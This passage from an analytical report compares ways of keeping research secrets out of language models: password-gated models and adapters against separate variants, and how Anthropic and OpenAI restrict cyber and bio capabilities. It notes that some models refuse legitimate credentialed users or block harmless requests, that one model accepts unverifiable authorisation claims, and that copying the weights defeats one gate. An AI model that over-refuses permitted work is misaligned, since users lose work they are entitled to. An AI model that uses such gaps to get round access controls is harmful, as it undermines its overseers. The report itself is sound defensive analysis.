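DOMBA also has a requirement that the laboratory may be unable to meet. Levels that share sensitive information have to go into the same group, so Segal and colleagues recommend drawing a graph in which a line connects any two levels that share a secret. The method works only if this graph consists of separate pieces, none of them too large. The experiment logs in C probably record both the batch sizes of A and the data proportions of B, so all three compartments would have to go into one group, leaving the second submodel with little to learn from.

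DOMBA also does not meet the standard of non-interference. Its limit applies to each token separately, so a factor of 2 could grow to about 1,000 over ten tokens. Anyone who copies the files can run one submodel without the other, which removes even that protection. Running two models for every answer also roughly doubles the computation. Segal and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the pair, but they did not test how much protection that model would keep.

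### What a gate costs to run and maintain

Much of the cost of a gated model comes after the initial training. The laboratory trains and serves only one set of weights, but it has to retrain the gate for every new secret or replacement key and retest it after any other fine-tuning.

Locking a model can make it worse for legitimate users. When He and colleagues locked mathematics in DeepSeek-7B-Math with a password, the model's score for summarising conversations fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.11, although they had not locked that ability. Their own adapters caused no such loss. A model may also refuse users who have the right credential, as GPT-4o did in PasswordEval when their requests looked like jailbreaks.

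The gated model is also more expensive to secure, because every machine that runs it holds all four secrets. If the laboratory has 100 servers and only five of them serve agents with clearance (invented figures), it must protect all 100 as carefully as its most valuable secret requires. With separate variants, only those five servers and the machines used to train and back up the restricted models need that much protection.

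Separate variants need more memory, though. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so sixteen full copies would need about 256. A rarely used variant also occupies expensive hardware while idle.

Adapters take up much less space than separate models. Each refusal adapter in Locket, a system by He and colleagues, has 1.6 to 1.7% as many weights as the base model, which is about a quarter of a gigabyte for Llama-3-8B. At this size, one base model and four adapters would need about 17 gigabytes. Attaching an adapter takes about 1 second and detaching it takes 0.02 seconds. The software needs to attach adapters only once per session, when the customer logs in, and the number attached doesn't affect how quickly the model starts answering.

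Locket's adapters make a model refuse, but the laboratory would need adapters that teach a model a secret. A and D would probably fit easily into an adapter of this size, but C might need a larger one. The laboratory would also have to keep these adapters off the engineering agent's machines to get the security benefit of separate variants.

### What the largest developers do

Anthropic and OpenAI each mainly put different safeguards around the same body of knowledge. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted individuals and organisations. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable's extra safeguards block risky tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It announced both on November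 9, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

External software makes most of these decisions. It checks whether the customer has access to Mythos and uses classifiers to screen Fable users' requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer it if it concerns cybersecurity, or Opus 5 if it concerns biology. This resembles using separate variants, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are general-purpose models, and nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic trained either one without material on the subject it handles.

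Anthropic also lets its business customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it, through a product that scans their code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. The laboratory could similarly let the engineering agent submit a failed training job to a service that runs a cleared model and returns only the repair. However, the repaired settings might reveal A.

OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to approved defenders through the Daybreak programme. For everyone else, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and monitoring. It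 also makes the model refuse more often for accounts that the company considers risky. This could work like a role signal, but OpenAI does not explain how it tells the model that an account is risky.

The Daybreak programme shows how much trained refusals limit what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completes 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests with all its safeguards in place. Approved defenders on the Blue tier get the same model without the external guardrails, and it still completes only 2.0%. Those on the Red tier get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for this work, which completes 95.0%.

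OpenAI therefore does use a separately trained variant, but it gives the variant to people with clearance, and everyone else keeps the original, Sol. Sol already has much of the ability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol scored higher on a harder attack-building test with the standard limit on turns, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter reports. Most of the difference in completed requests must come from how often each model refuses, so OpenAI is not keeping the knowledge out of Sol's training.

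Neither programme relies on a secret string in the prompt. OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak users, monitors them and makes them attest to how they will use the model. Since September 2026, it has also required people with individual accounts to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who they are. There is good reason not to leave this check to the model, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

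These safeguards take a lot of work to maintain. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It retests the model against every jailbreak from earlier rounds, has people and automated attackers search for new ones, and keeps a team available around the clock to respond to them. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is why OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the refusals.

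Safeguards also affect legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work not directly related to cybersecurity.

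All of this concerns misuse, which is a different problem from protecting trade secrets. Knowledge of biology or software flaws is useful to many honest customers, and much of it is public. Removing it would make a model worse for these customers, so developers have a strong reason to keep it and try to judge who is asking and why. The laboratory's engineering agent, by contrast, doesn't need A, which comes from a small set of documents that the laboratory can leave out of training. A single correct answer also reveals all of A, whereas an attacker usually needs a lot of help to build a working cyberattack.

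The developers' preference for safeguards around one model is therefore weak evidence about how to protect research secrets. Their announcements also reveal little about how they protect their own secrets. Anthropic says it trained Fable 5.1 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but it does not specify whether the private datasets include its own research. OpenAI does not discuss in its two announcements whether the models its staff and agents use have learned the company's research secrets.

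The closest commercial example is the scheme that Bhatt and colleagues describe for Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which combines separate variants with an external gate.
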